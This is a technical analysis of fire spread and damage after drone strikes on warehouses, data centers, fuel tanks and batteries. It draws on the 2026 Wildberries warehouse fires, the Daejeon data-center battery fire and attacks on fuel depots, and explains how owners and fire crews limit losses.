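The warhead's brief flash can ignite plastic film, torn cardboard and dust, but rarely solid goods. Hot casing fragments lodge in packed goods, which may smoulder before flames appear. Any fuel left in the drone ignites more easily than the goods. Twenty litres of petrol contain about 640 megajoules, roughly the heat in 30 kilograms of mixed goods, but petrol spreads across the floor and burns quickly, so a fire that would normally start in one carton may start in dozens.

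A severed cable can start another fire some distance from the explosion. Circuit breakers normally cut the current within a fraction of a second, but a damaged conductor can arc at a current too low to trip them. In a data hall, UPS batteries can keep feeding a damaged cable after the grid supply fails, so firefighters need to know that both are off. The batteries and the generators' diesel are also fire hazards.

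Flames climb quickly through tall storage racks because each burning pallet heats the one above it. Fire engineers often model such a fire with a heat output that grows with the square of time and reaches one megawatt in 75 seconds. At that rate, the fire would reach 16 megawatts after five minutes and 64 after ten. Smoke collects under the roof, and once the smoke layer reaches about 500°C, it radiates up to 20 kilowatts onto each square metre below, enough to ignite cardboard that no flame has touched.

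Sprinklers are meant to stop the fire long before that. A common American design for high storage assumes that 12 heads will open, each protecting about 9 square metres, so the pumps and pipes can supply enough water for a fire of roughly 110 square metres. An explosion that scatters burning goods over a larger area may open more heads than the pumps can feed. It may also break a pipe, spilling water and reducing the pressure at the heads beyond the break. A ring main with section valves limits this loss, as it does for a broken cooling pipe.

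If a full warehouse stayed sealed, the air inside could burn only a small fraction of its goods. The invented hall of 144,000 cubic metres contains about 170 tonnes of air, and each kilogram of air can support the release of about 3 MJ. That is enough to burn at most 26 tonnes of goods, or about 2 kilograms per square metre of floor. Kotovsk's designers planned for 54 million items in 108,000 square metres, or 500 per square metre. At an assumed 300 grams each, including packaging, that is 150 kilograms per square metre, about 70 times what the enclosed air could burn.

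Any burning beyond the first 1 or 2 per cent therefore depends on air from outside. One open loading door three metres square lets in enough air to sustain a fire of about 23 megawatts, by a standard rule for fires in rooms, and a large warehouse has dozens of such doors. A hole in the roof lets hot gas out at the top and draws fresh air in through the doors. It also reduces the heat and smoke spreading sideways under the roof and lets crews see where they are going, which is why designers install smoke vents. The hole does the most harm when the sprinklers have failed and no crew has arrived.

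Insulated panels add little heat but can carry fire a long way because they run the whole length of the building. A panel with 100 millimetres of polyisocyanurate, a common rigid foam, contains around 100 MJ per square metre, compared with 3,000 for the stock in the Kotovsk estimate. The panels' steel skins normally shield the foam, but a blast that tears the skins or opens the joints exposes it. Polystyrene cores melt and can drip as they burn, while mineral wool cores do not burn.

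### How heat brings down the roof

Steel loses strength and stiffness long before it melts. The loss of stiffness matters because it makes a slender column buckle under a smaller load. Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, gives the following values for the strength and stiffness of hot structural steel of ordinary grades, as shares of their room-temperature values.

| Steel temperature | Yield strength | Stiffness |
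|---|---|---|
| 400°C | 100% | 70% |
| 500°C | 78% | 60% |
| 600°C | 47% | 31% |
| 700°C | 23% | 13% |
| 800°C | 11% | 9% |

The steel's heating rate depends mainly on its thickness. The standard test fire passes 600°C after about 6 minutes and 700°C after about 12. In that fire, Eurocode's heating formula gives roughly 11 minutes for an unprotected 10-millimetre plate heated on both faces to reach 600°C, and about 16 minutes for a 20-millimetre plate. A purlin of 2-millimetre steel follows the air temperature closely and reaches 600°C in about 7 minutes. A real warehouse fire may heat the steel more slowly than the test at first, because the flames start at one point, and then faster.

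Building rules in many countries do not require fire protection on steel that supports only a roof, so the frame of a single-storey shed is often unprotected. Flying debris can knock protective coatings off frames that have them.

A steel frame under a heavy roof can fail at a lower temperature than one under a light roof, even if its beams are sized for the extra weight. There is usually little snow on the roof during a fire, so a frame under light sheeting carries only a small part of its design load, whereas a concrete roof's weight is always present. For a roof of 15 kilograms per square metre designed for 0.6 kPa of snow, with no allowance for wind or hanging services, the Eurocode formula gives a failure temperature of about 785°C. Adding 180 kilograms of concrete per square metre and enlarging the beams to match lowers it to about 570°C. The tornado-resistant concrete roofs on some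 data halls could therefore fall sooner in a fire, unless the designer protects the beams or makes them stronger than the roof requires. This estimate ignores the heat that the concrete absorbs from the steel beneath it.

Heated steel also expands. A 60-metre line of roof beams grows by about half a metre between room temperature and 600°C and pushes the columns outwards. As the beams weaken, they sag and pull on the columns, which may then lean inwards and bring wall panels with them. If the explosion has already bent a column or removed a brace, a smaller loss of strength in the fire can cause this.

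Once the roof has collapsed, firefighters cannot safely enter, and the fallen roof sheets shield the burning goods from water. Crews often have to pull the wreckage apart with excavators to reach what is still smouldering. This probably explains much of why large warehouse fires last so long. A fire that burns for four days may have stopped spreading earlier.

### The Wildberries fires

Ukraine began striking Wildberries warehouses on 18 July 2026. Ukrainian officials say the company supplied the Russian army with drone components and other equipment, which Moscow denies. By mid-August drones had struck about 20 of the company's sites, according to the Associated Press report *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale* (PBS NewsHour, 2026). The buildings belong to one company and many are recent, so they make a better comparison than a mixture of factories and depots would.

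Not every strike caused a large fire. Meduza's *Ukraine keeps striking Wildberries warehouses. Here’s the toll so far* (2026) lists nine strikes between 18 and 24 July, five of which led to major or long-lasting fires. Crews quickly put out the fire in Kotovsk, the Koledino warehouse carried on as normal, and the Voronezh warehouse reopened after half a day. The size of the fire at the ninth site, in Simferopol, is not given. A list of one company's sites is less biased towards strikes with visible smoke than a collection of separate news stories, though it may still omit strikes that did almost no damage.

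One of the largest fires was at the Wildberries warehouse in Elektrostal, east of Moscow. It started on 18 July, and the Russian business daily Ведомости's *Пожар на складе Wildberries в Электростали полностью потушен* (2026) reported it fully out on the 21st. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces put the burning area at 188,000 square metres, according to Радіо Свобода's *Дрони ЗСУ вдарили по складу Wildberries у Московській області* (2026). NV (2026), also citing a Ukrainian drone unit, gives 188,000 square metres as the size of the warehouse, so somebody may have confused the two. Meduza's *Ukraine’s strike on Russian retail giant Wildberries’ warehouses may have cost sellers* (2026) gives the building 250,000 square metres. Satellite pictures in RFE/RL's *Satellite Images Reveal Damage To Russia's Wildberries Warehouses* show that the building had almost completely burned out by 5 August.

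A fire at a Wildberries warehouse in the Samara region burned 160,000 of 180,000 square metres and destroyed all the goods, according to 161.ru's *Склад Wildberries в Самарской области сгорел дотла* (2026). It lasted more than a day. A fire at another Wildberries warehouse, in the Vladimir region, covered 100,000 square metres and was fought by 203 firefighters, according to GDN Online's *Hundreds of firefighters battle blaze at Wildberries warehouse in Russia's Vladimir region*.

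Other fires stopped partway through the building. *One-fifth of Wildberries warehouse in Bashkortostan gutted by fire following Ukrainian strike* describes satellite pictures of a warehouse at Chishmy after a strike on 13 August. The pictures show almost 30,000 square metres burned and drone impact marks on other parts of the roof. Those other hits either started no fire or started fires that went out before they burned through the roof, though the goods below may still be spoiled.

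On 7 August, three drones hit the roof of a Wildberries warehouse in Yekaterinburg while air defences shot down eight, according to hromadske's *Drones hit Wildberries warehouse 2,000 km inside Russia* (2026). The article gives the building's area as 110,000 to 150,000 square metres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Russian retail giant’s warehouse burns after Ukraine's latest long-range drone attack* (2026) reported that the hits started a fire, but that Wildberries said most of the merchandise was undamaged. The company made a similar statement about Ryazan, according to Litvinova's *Ukraine hits more outlets of Russia's largest online marketplace* (2026).

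Those statements may be unreliable. After a strike near Voronezh on 11 August, the authorities reported fires of 16,000 and 20,000 square metres at two warehouses, and the company said much of the stock had survived, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *One of Wildberries’ major distribution centers near Voronezh has been attacked*. *Wildberries warehouse in Voronezh Region of Russian Federation following drone attack* gives a later estimate, based on satellite pictures, of about 70,000 square metres, nearly twice the official total. The fire may have grown after the authorities announced their figures, but an early official area is still better treated as a minimum. No published inventory supports the claim that most goods at Yekaterinburg were saved.

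The table compares the burned areas, with an accidental fire from 2024 for reference. The shares are simple division.

| Site and date | Building, m² | Burned, m² | Share of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shushary, January 2024 (accident) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| Elektrostal, 18 July 2026 | 250,000 | 188,000 or more | at least 75% |
| Kotovsk, 18 July 2026 | 108,000 | unpublished | probably small |
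| Samara region, August 2026 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 89% |
| Yekaterinburg, 7 August 2026 | 110,000–150,000 | unpublished | unknown |
| Near Voronezh, 11 August 2026 | 152,900 | 36,000 to about 70,000 | 24–46% |
| Chishmy, 13 August 2026 | about 150,000 | almost 30,000 | about 20% |
| Kotovsk, 26 August 2026 | 108,000 | over 100,000 | over 90% |

Estimates for the whole company vary for similar reasons. *Ukrainian attacks pose a growing problem for the Russian economy* (Rudnik, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate that 25 per cent of the company's 5.2 million square metres had been destroyed at 21 sites by 5 August. That averages about 62,000 square metres per site, well short of a whole building. Later that month, the Associated Press cited estimates of up to 20 per cent, while Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that seven of the ten largest centres were out of operation. *Is a fifth or well over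 half of Wildberries gone* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains that the answer depends on what one counts. A warehouse that has lost a fifth of its floor may be entirely closed, so counting closed sites gives a higher figure than counting burned floor.

### Why some buildings survived

Kotovsk is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because drones hit the same building twice. After the first strike, on 18 July, crews extinguished the fire quickly and the warehouse partly reopened five days later. Seven workers died, even though little of the floor was lost. On 26 August, air defences shot down 16 of 19 drones, but the other three hit the building and it burned to the ground, according to the regional governor in Meduza's *Wildberries warehouse in Russia completely destroyed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). ABC News' *A Wildberries depot in Russia is hit again and destroyed* (2026)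 reports that Wildberries confirmed the fire but did not describe the damage.

The frame, panels and layout were presumably much the same on both dates, so they cannot easily explain the difference, but the sprinklers may have changed. A company that reopens after five days may still be waiting for replacement pipes and pumps, and it may have put off repairing damaged fire doors or walls. That could plausibly explain the second result, but nobody has published the state of the sprinkler system on either date. The number of drones that hit the building in July and the type of warheads they carried are also unknown.

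The number of hits alone explains little about the extent of fire damage. Three drones hit Yekaterinburg and three hit Kotovsk in August. One building reportedly kept most of its goods, while the other burned down. Warhead size does not seem decisive either. The two S-300 missiles at Korotych started a fire of only about 300 square metres, although each probably carried much more explosive than a typical drone.

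Contents are the most commonly cited cause. Analysts who spoke to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) pointed to flammable goods packed into very large buildings. This helps explain why Wildberries warehouses burn better than a store of steel parts would, but it explains less well why one of them burned and another did not, since they handle the same range of goods. The goods near each hit could still matter, because clothes and cosmetics burn differently from tinned food or washing machines, but the company has not said what they were.

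Fire walls may have stopped some fires partway. The burned areas near Voronezh and at Chishmy may end at such walls, at gaps between buildings, or where crews stopped the flames. Satellite pictures are not enough to tell which without plans of the buildings. An investigator would check whether each wall passed through the roof, whether its doors closed, and whether conveyor openings had working shutters.

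Workers and Wildberries gave conflicting accounts of the response at Elektrostal. According to Meduza's *They pried the gates open with their hands*, workers said the alarm sounded only when there was already a large cloud of smoke, or not at all. Some said supervisors kept them inside. Wildberries denied this and said its emergency systems had worked properly and on time. The workers could see what happened in their own sections but not in the whole building, and an alarm could have sounded in some parts and not others. Evacuations also tend to leave doors open, which saves lives but lets in air that feeds the fire.

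There may be no detailed investigation, because the building may not have been insured. After a large insured fire, an adjuster usually establishes where it started, which sprinklers opened and how each wall held up. Market participants told Russian media that Wildberries typically does not insure its buildings, according to Meduza's report on the sellers' losses. One insurance executive estimated that only 5 to 7 per cent of the sellers had any policy and that 10 to 20 per cent of those policies covered sabotage, which implies that at most 1.4 per cent were insured against it.

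A fire can destroy stock worth far more than the building. The same report estimated that rebuilding Elektrostal and Kotovsk would cost 22 to 36 billion roubles, while the stock in them was worth 150 to 235 billion, roughly four to eleven times as much. The estimate assumed heavy losses at both sites, but Kotovsk's first fire turned out to be smaller than that.

### Fires with one drone and with none

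A Russian drone strike on a logistics center near Kyiv belonging to Epicentr, a Ukrainian home-improvement chain, started a fire that covered 17,000 square metres and took more than ten hours to put out, according to Ukrinform's *Firefighters battle blaze in Kyiv region for over 10 hours*. The report mentions a single drone. About 400 firefighters fought the blaze with over 100 vehicles and other units, two helicopters, a fire train and four robots, and they also had to protect nearby buildings. The emergency service said the large area, heavy smoke and full shelves made the fire hard to fight.

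At Epicentr, there was about one firefighter for every 43 square metres of fire, compared with one for nearly 500 in the Vladimir region. These ratios don't show that the larger response kept the Epicentr fire small. Epicentr's building may have been smaller or better divided, and once a fire has covered 100,000 square metres, crews can do little except protect the surroundings. The first half hour matters more than the total number of people who eventually arrive, and neither report describes it.

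Wildberries lost most of a warehouse to fire before any drone had reached the company's buildings. The fire broke out on 13 January 2024 at Shushary, near St Petersburg, and spread through 70,000 square metres, according to the emergencies ministry, cited in The Moscow Times' *Blaze Engulfs Russian Online Retailer's Warehouse* (2024). Associated Press' *A huge fire engulfs a warehouse in Russia* reported that about 50,000 square metres collapsed. Russian Life's *Wildberries* (2024) says the fire began among household chemicals at seven in the morning, in a building of 100,000 square metres with 1,800 employees inside. More than 270 firefighters contained it a few hours later.

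Investigators suspected that a wiring fault caused the fire at Wildberries' St. Petersburg warehouse, and someone had reportedly switched off the alarm after repeated false alarms (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Police search Wildberries HQ in Moscow following St. Petersburg warehouse fire*). They were also looking into whether anyone had ever inspected the building. Wildberries' founder said the company had followed every fire-safety rule (Ильяшов, *Глава Wildberries заявила о соблюдении норм безопасности на сгоревшем складе*).

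The Shushary fire, which may have started with a single wiring fault, destroyed a larger share of its building than the drones did near Voronezh or at Chishmy. It is one accident, chosen because it was disastrous, and most warehouse fires go out early. But it shows that a full warehouse can burn down without broken pipes or a hole in its roof. A poor fire-safety record before a war is therefore relevant to an insurer's losses during it.

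### How a data hall compares

A data hall usually has less to burn than a warehouse. Linwood's example rack holds about 1,360 kilograms of equipment, most of it metal. If 5 to 10 per cent of that is plastic and resin, and each rack with its share of the aisle takes up 3 square metres, the fire load is about 600 to 1,100 MJ per square metre. The estimate for a full warehouse is 3,000, and Eurocode 1, the European standard on loads, gives an average of 420 for offices. The data hall figures are also estimates, and large bundles of cable or stored packaging could raise them considerably.

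The material also burns more slowly, because circuit boards normally contain flame retardants, steel cabinets separate one rack's contents from the next, and the hall has no ten-metre stacks of cardboard. Part of this advantage can be lost if staff keep boxes and pallets in the hall while they install new equipment, and at large AI sites installation goes on for months at a time.

Cable trays are the most obvious path for fire to spread from rack to rack. In fire-safety models for power stations, flames travel sideways along a tray of cool cables at about 1 metre an hour if the insulation is a heat-resistant plastic that sets hard, and about 3 metres an hour if it is ordinary plastic that melts. At those rates a cable fire would take days to cross a 200-metre hall, but it can spread faster where a layer of hot smoke has preheated the tray, and flames climb vertical runs much faster. Builders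 usually seal the holes where cables pass through fire walls, but a blast that pulls on the cables can open those seals.

A steel-clad data hall can have the same panels and roof insulation as a warehouse, so fire can still spread through them even though the hall's contents have a lower fire load. Mineral wool panels or foam systems that have passed large-scale fire tests reduce this risk. The air supply may also be similar. A data hall has fewer loading doors, but one cooled with outdoor air has large wall openings, and the dampers that should close them need power and an undamaged frame.

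Data halls generally have better smoke detection than industrial buildings. Many continuously draw air through pipes to a sensitive detector, which can pick up an overheating component well before there are flames. After an explosion, dust could set off every detector at once, so the alarms would not show staff where the fire was. Cameras and heat sensors would then be more useful, if their cables had survived.

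Gas suppression works best in a closed room. The systems release a chemical agent or an inert gas such as nitrogen, and the room has to hold enough of it for about ten minutes to keep the fire from restarting. A torn roof lets the gas escape. A large hall also needs a lot of gas. Filling 40 per cent of the invented hall's volume with inert gas, allowing for leakage during filling, would take about 73,000 cubic metres, or roughly 3,000 large cylinders. Gas is therefore more practical in small electrical rooms, and large halls normally depend on water.

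Many data halls use pre-action sprinklers, whose pipes contain air until a detector signals a fire, so a blast that breaks a pipe does not immediately release water onto the racks. Once the valve opens, though, water escapes at the break, as it would in a warehouse, and does not reach the heads beyond it. Someone then has to find the break and close the valve for that section, preferably without cutting off water to the part of the hall that is burning.

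Fire should spread more slowly through a well-run data hall than through a full warehouse, which gives crews a better chance to confine it. The proportion of the buildings that burned at Elektrostal or Kotovsk would therefore be a poor guide to how much of such a hall would burn. Those cases become more relevant if the hall's panels have a combustible core, if it stores a lot of packaging, or if further attacks keep crews out. But the burned area can understate the loss in a data hall, because smoke can ruin equipment a long way from the flames.

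### Smoke, acid and water on electronics

Server fans carry smoke through a hall quickly. If air removed all 10 megawatts of heat from the invented hall and warmed by 15 degrees, the fans would have to move about 550 cubic metres per second. At that rate, a volume equal to all the air in the hall would pass through the servers every four or five minutes. Liquid-cooled servers draw in less air. Stopping the fans limits smoke contamination, but the owner has to shut down the servers first or they will overheat.

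Soot consists of fine carbon particles with acids and tar on them. It can bridge the narrow gaps between contacts and let a small current leak across, especially when it absorbs moisture. It also settles on heat sinks, optical connectors and fan bearings. A machine may start normally after a fire and fail weeks later.

The worst acid often comes from PVC, a plastic common in cable insulation. Burning PVC releases hydrogen chloride, a gas that forms hydrochloric acid when it meets moisture. The acid attacks copper, silver and the zinc coating on steel. The resulting zinc chloride absorbs more water, so corrosion continues after the smoke has gone. Cables without chlorine or other halogens avoid most of this damage. Some American cables use fluorine-based plastics, which resist ignition but can release hydrogen fluoride if they burn.

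A small fire can contaminate a lot of equipment. If 100 kilograms of PVC cable compound burn and give off 25 kilograms of hydrogen chloride, which settles evenly on 100,000 square metres of racks, boards, walls and ducts, each square centimetre receives 25 micrograms. Restoration firms usually consider boards worth cleaning at a few tens of micrograms per square centimetre and become doubtful near 100. In practice the deposits are uneven, and much of the gas would escape through an open roof, so some racks might need only a wipe while others were beyond repair.

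Corrosion can become visible within hours or days, depending on the humidity. Once the fire service allows entry, the owner's first job is to keep the power off and dry the air to below about 40 per cent relative humidity. That slows the damage and gives specialists time to swab surfaces in each part of the hall and measure the chloride. Restarting a machine to see whether it works draws in more soot and puts voltage across wet or dirty contacts.

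Clean water on an unpowered circuit board often leaves no lasting damage once the board has dried completely. If the board is powered, the water conducts current between contacts and can corrode the copper within minutes. Firefighting water is rarely clean, because it has run through soot, insulation and concrete dust. Twelve warehouse sprinklers can release about 4.5 cubic metres a minute, or 270 an hour. A typical design flow for a data hall is about 0.85 cubic metres a minute. Over an hour, that puts 4 litres on each square metre of the invented hall if the water spreads across the whole floor. Water that runs under a raised floor reaches cables and connectors that the fire never touched.

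Specialists can clean more equipment than owners often expect. They vacuum off loose soot, wash metal cabinets and bare circuit boards with a mild detergent and purified water, and dry them in warm, dry air. Cold plates and sealed coolant pipes may need only external cleaning if the loop stayed closed. Fans, air filters and backup batteries are usually cheaper to replace. Optical transceivers need to be inspected under a microscope, and many will not be worth the time. Hard disks that take in air through a filter should go to data-recovery specialists before anyone powers them on, but helium-filled disks are sealed against smoke.

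An AI rack costs $3 million or more, so even an expensive cleaning job could pay for itself. But the manufacturer may refuse to honour warranties or service contracts on cleaned machines, and an AI developer may not want hardware with an uncertain failure rate in a cluster where one bad part can interrupt a long training run. Owners can settle these questions with the manufacturer and the insurer in advance, including who takes the samples and what chloride level counts as a total loss. After a fire, the negotiations could take longer than the cleaning, and the boards would continue to corrode in the meantime.

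## Fuel tanks and batteries on site

Most of the liquid fuel at a data center is stored outside the hall, in tanks that feed the backup generators. A hypothetical hall with a 10-megawatt computing load would need about 130 cubic metres of diesel to run for two days. Burning that diesel would release between a third and two thirds as much heat as burning everything combustible in the hall. The batteries would release far less heat, but some of them are inside the building.

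### What a site stores

Large diesel generators burn about 73 gallons an hour for each megawatt, and most sites store enough fuel for about 48 hours, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*. At 500 megawatts, a 48-hour supply is about 1.75 million gallons, or 6,600 cubic metres. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end of on-site storage at 96 hours. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators and has an interest in making diesel look impractical, but its consumption figure is plausible because it implies a normal engine efficiency of about 36 per cent.

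The fuel is spread over many tanks, some directly under the generators and others, larger day tanks or bulk tanks, nearby, as Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* describes. Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media. That is an average of about 2.6 megawatts each, and a generator of that size needs about 34 cubic metres of fuel to run for 48 hours. This is within the range of the bulk tanks that the manufacturer Western Global recommends for data centers, which hold 12 to 69 cubic metres. A big site needs many tanks, as Amazon applied for a permit for 99 diesel generators at one planned group of four buildings.

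Some sites generate their own power from natural gas, using turbines or piston engines. Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, reports on a data center with 62 gas generators that lacked permits. Gas normally arrives by pipeline, so these sites store almost none, and the generators stop if the supply is cut. For this reason, Caterpillar's *On-site Power for Data Centers* describes a hypothetical site that backs up its gas generators with diesel ones.

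The lithium-ion batteries of a UPS can supply power for only a few minutes. Larger batteries, which smooth the site's demand or store energy for longer, usually stand in the yard in steel containers that hold several megawatt-hours each. A burning lithium-ion battery releases roughly five to ten times the electrical energy it can store, because its electrolyte and plastics burn too. The table uses that range, and its figures are estimates for typical equipment.

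| Store | Quantity | Supply | Heat if all of it burns, GJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel for one 2.6 MW generator | 34 m³ | 48 hours | 1,200 |
| Yard battery container | 4 MWh | 1 hour at 4 MW | 70–140 |
| UPS batteries for 10 MW | 0.8 MWh | 5 minutes | 15–30 |
| Gas in 300 m of 200 mm pipe at 30 bar | 0.2 tonnes | a few minutes at most | about 11 |

The figure for gas assumes that a person or an automatic valve shuts off the supply immediately. Until then the pipeline keeps feeding the leak, so the shutoff valve's location and its ability to close without power matter more than the amount of gas in the pipe. Natural gas rises and disperses outdoors, but it can build up and explode in an enclosed generator room.

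### From a puncture to a fire

A punctured tank usually leaks first. Diesel standing 2 metres above a hole 2 centimetres wide leaks at about 70 litres a minute, so a full 34-cubic-metre tank would take most of a day to drain, giving staff time to pump the fuel into another tank. A long tear empties the tank in minutes.

Many data center fuel tanks have two walls. QTS's *Are diesel generators used*, a data center operator's answer to neighbours' questions, describes double-walled tanks with leak monitoring. If the inner wall corrodes or a weld cracks, the outer wall holds the fuel and a sensor raises the alarm. This design protects against slow leaks, but a casing fragment that reaches the inner wall has already pierced the outer one, so fuel can escape through the hole.

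Whether the spilled fuel burns depends largely on its flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to catch fire briefly. Petrol's flash point is about −40°C, that of most crude oil is below room temperature, and diesel's is at least 52 to 55°C, depending on the national standard. A petrol spill therefore gives off flammable vapour in any weather, and on a still day the vapour can drift a long way, as it did at Buncefield. Diesel spilled on cool ground gives off too little vapour to ignite unless something heats it first, as a nearby fire may do after an explosion.

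Once diesel is burning, its flash point no longer provides protection, because the flames keep the surface hot. A large pool burns down by about 3 millimetres a minute, not much slower than petrol, so how long the fire lasts depends on the depth of the fuel. A spill 1 centimetre deep burns for three or four minutes, while a storage tank filled to 10 metres can burn for more than two days.

Burning crude oil can also cause a boilover, a danger that diesel mostly lacks. Heat moves down through the crude until it reaches the water at the bottom of the tank. The water flashes to steam and throws burning oil over the surroundings.

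### Distance, bunds and drains

The heat that a fire radiates onto a distant surface falls with the square of the distance:

q = f × Q / (4πR²)

Here q is the heat reaching each square metre, Q is the fire's total heat output, f is the share that leaves as radiation, and R is the distance from the middle of the fire. Suppose a 34-cubic-metre tank empties into a walled area of 60 square metres and the fuel catches fire. The pool gives off about 100 megawatts, of which 18 per cent is radiation, according to a common formula. A surface 10 metres from the centre receives about 15 kilowatts per square metre. This falls to about 4 at 20 metres and about 1 at 40 metres, which is roughly the strength of full sunlight. Engineers commonly double the result because the calculation treats the fire as a point and ignores wind, which can tilt the flames towards a neighbouring structure.

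A second tank 10 metres away warms slowly because it contains nearly 29 tonnes of diesel. If its exposed side absorbs heat over 15 square metres, the fuel warms by about 14 degrees an hour and takes about two and a half hours to rise from 20°C to its flash point of 55°C. The pool fire lasts about three hours. At 20 metres, the fuel would take ten hours to reach 55°C, and the fire would burn out long before then. The warmest fuel collects at the top, so it reaches its flash point sooner than this average suggests. The bare steel above the liquid also heats much faster than the steel below, which the fuel cools, so fire crews spray water on the upper part of neighbouring tanks.

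The walls around a tank, called a bund or dike, keep spilled fuel on the site and keep the pool small. Inside the bund, the same 34 cubic metres burns for three hours in one place. Without it, the fuel could spread 1 centimetre deep over 3,400 square metres of flat concrete and reach the hall, the coolers and the other generators. That fire would burn out in minutes, but it might ignite other things first.

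NFPA 30, the US fire code for flammable and combustible liquids, requires a bund to hold the contents of the largest tank inside it. The ground must slope away from the tanks so that burning fuel doesn't collect underneath them. Some sites drain spills into a separate basin, which moves the fire away from the tanks. Diesel floats on water, so hoses can fill a bund until burning fuel spills over the top. Firefighting foam smothers the fire with far less liquid. Burning fuel can also escape through a rainwater valve left open at the bottom of the bund.

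The code allows small tanks to stand close to each other and to buildings. The gap between two neighbouring tanks must be at least a sixth of their combined diameters and never less than 3 feet (0.9 metres), so two tanks 3 metres across may be 1 metre apart. Under the basic rule, a 9,000-gallon (34 cubic metre) tank may stand 5 feet (1.5 metres) from an important building on the same property. These distances suit accidents in which one tank leaks and the fire service comes. A warhead can puncture both tanks at once, and if both empty, a bund sized for the larger one will overflow.

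Owners who want more protection than the code requires can give each tank its own bund, put a solid wall between groups of tanks, or bury the bulk storage. Burial shields tanks from fragments and radiant heat, but it makes leaks harder to find, and repairs require digging. Poligon Media, which investigated two depots in Russia's Rostov region that burned in August 2024, found that above-ground tanks had replaced underground ones there several years before the war.

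### Batteries and the Daejeon fire

Above a certain temperature, often between 130 and 200°C, the materials inside a lithium-ion cell react with one another and release heat. These reactions speed up steeply as the temperature rises, while the cell's heat loss to its surroundings grows only in proportion. Once the cell makes heat faster than it loses it, nothing inside the cell stops the process, which engineers call thermal runaway. The cell vents hot, flammable gas and heats the cells beside it until they do the same.

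This chain makes battery fires hard to stop. A suppression gas can put out the flames, but it removes little heat, so the next cell may still overheat and fail. Water can cool the cells, but it has to reach them inside modules and cabinets. Damaged cells can also reignite hours or days later. Cells with iron phosphate cathodes generally withstand higher temperatures and release less heat than those with nickel and cobalt, but they also give off flammable gas.

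On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out on the fifth floor of the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a South Korean government data center. Technicians had been disconnecting a UPS battery module to move it, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by 'digital Pearl Harbor'*. The fire and the shutdown halted 647 government services, as BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reported. Crews controlled the fire after about 10 hours and extinguished it after almost 22.

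The Asia Business Daily reported that thermal runaway was the direct cause of the fire. The gas extinguishing system went off but had little effect, and firefighters avoided using large amounts of water for fear of damaging the computers and data. *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*, in the same newspaper, reported that the nickel-cobalt-manganese batteries were supplied in 2014 and were past their recommended life of 10 years. Police investigated four people on suspicion of negligence. An old battery, a mistake during the work, or both may have started the fire, so the case is weak evidence of how readily a healthy battery burns after an explosion.

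The batteries held little fuel compared with a diesel tank, but they were so close to the servers that crews could not flood them without wetting the servers too. If the batteries are in a separate fire compartment, crews can flood them and keep the servers dry. At a parliamentary hearing that October, the acting head of South Korea's fire agency was asked whether data centers keep batteries and servers in separate rooms, The Asia Business Daily reported.

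Smoke is the other reason to separate them. In fire tests, lithium-ion cells have released roughly 20 to 200 milligrams of hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas, per watt-hour of capacity. If all the UPS batteries for a 10-megawatt hall burned, they could release 17 to 170 kilograms of it. The lower figure is similar to the amount of hydrogen chloride released by burning 100 kilograms of PVC cable.

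Placing batteries in the yard keeps that smoke out of the building unless a fan draws it in or it enters through an open wall. The US battery standard NFPA 855 generally requires 10 feet (3 metres) between an outdoor battery and a building, with exceptions that depend on fire tests. Fire crews often let a burning container burn out while they cool the ones on either side. Owners should assume that a battery dented or pierced in an explosion may overheat later, even if it isn't smoking.

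### What strikes on fuel depots show

A missile can damage one fuel tank without putting the rest of the depot out of service. *Houthi attack on Saudi Aramco plant damages oil tank* (TRT World, 2020) reports that in November 2020 a missile hit the roof of a diesel tank at Saudi Aramco's depot in north Jeddah and tore a hole about 2 metres square. An Aramco official told China Daily (2020) that the tank held about 480,000 barrels (76,000 cubic metres). Staff started the tank's built-in firefighting system within a minute, the fire was out in about 40 minutes, and the other 12 tanks stayed in service. These figures come from the company, but it gave them to reporters on a tour of the site, and a large tank fire is hard to hide.

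The September 2019 attack on Aramco's plants at Abqaiq and Khurais caused many separate fires. Pinheiro's *Beyond the Call of Duty*, an article in Aramco's own newspaper, counts 16 at Abqaiq, all out within seven hours. Operators closed more than 100 emergency valves to stop the flow of crude oil, and one team climbed a ladder beside a burning tank to shut a gas line by hand. Defense Update noted that satellite images showed punctured tanks but no structural damage of the kind a major explosion would cause. Aramco's newspaper had an interest in praising the response. It correctly states that Khurais was producing again within a day, but the Congressional Research Service put the restored share at 30 per cent.

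Fires at other depots lasted much longer. On 18 August 2024, debris from a drone hit by air defences fell on a depot at Proletarsk, in the Rostov region, and set diesel alight, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Oil depot fire in Russia's Rostov Oblast extinguished*. The fire burned for over two weeks, covered 10,000 square metres at its height and injured at least 49 firefighters, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Oil depot fire in Russia's Rostov region extinguished* (2024). RBC-Ukraine's *Satellite image shows Rostov oil depot after 16-day blaze* reports that more than 30 of the depot's 74 tanks were damaged.

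A drone strike on an oil depot at Engels in January 2025 started a fire that took five days to put out. The governor described a controlled burn-off (Meduza's *Fire at Russian oil depot sparked by Ukrainian drone strike extinguished* (2025)). A long fire therefore does not always mean that crews have lost control, as they may let a tank burn itself empty while they protect its neighbours. Two firefighters still died at Engels, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian oil depot burns for fourth day after two Ukrainian drone strikes*.

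Most of the tank fires in the Gulf in 2026 with a published duration were short. The exception was at Kuwait's airport, where drones set fuel tanks alight on 25 March. Crews needed 58 hours to put the fire out, with help from the army, the National Guard and the oil industry (Qatar News Agency, *Kuwait Fire Force Extinguishes Blaze at Kuwait International Airport Fuel Tanks*). An earlier fire at the airport's tanks, on 8 March, was under control the same day (Petra, *Kuwait Airport Fuel Tanks Fire Brought Under Control, No Injuries Reported*, 2026). A third, on 1 April, apparently was too, but the only source is a market-news feed. Nobody has published how many tanks burned in each fire, but the number would probably explain much of the difference in duration.

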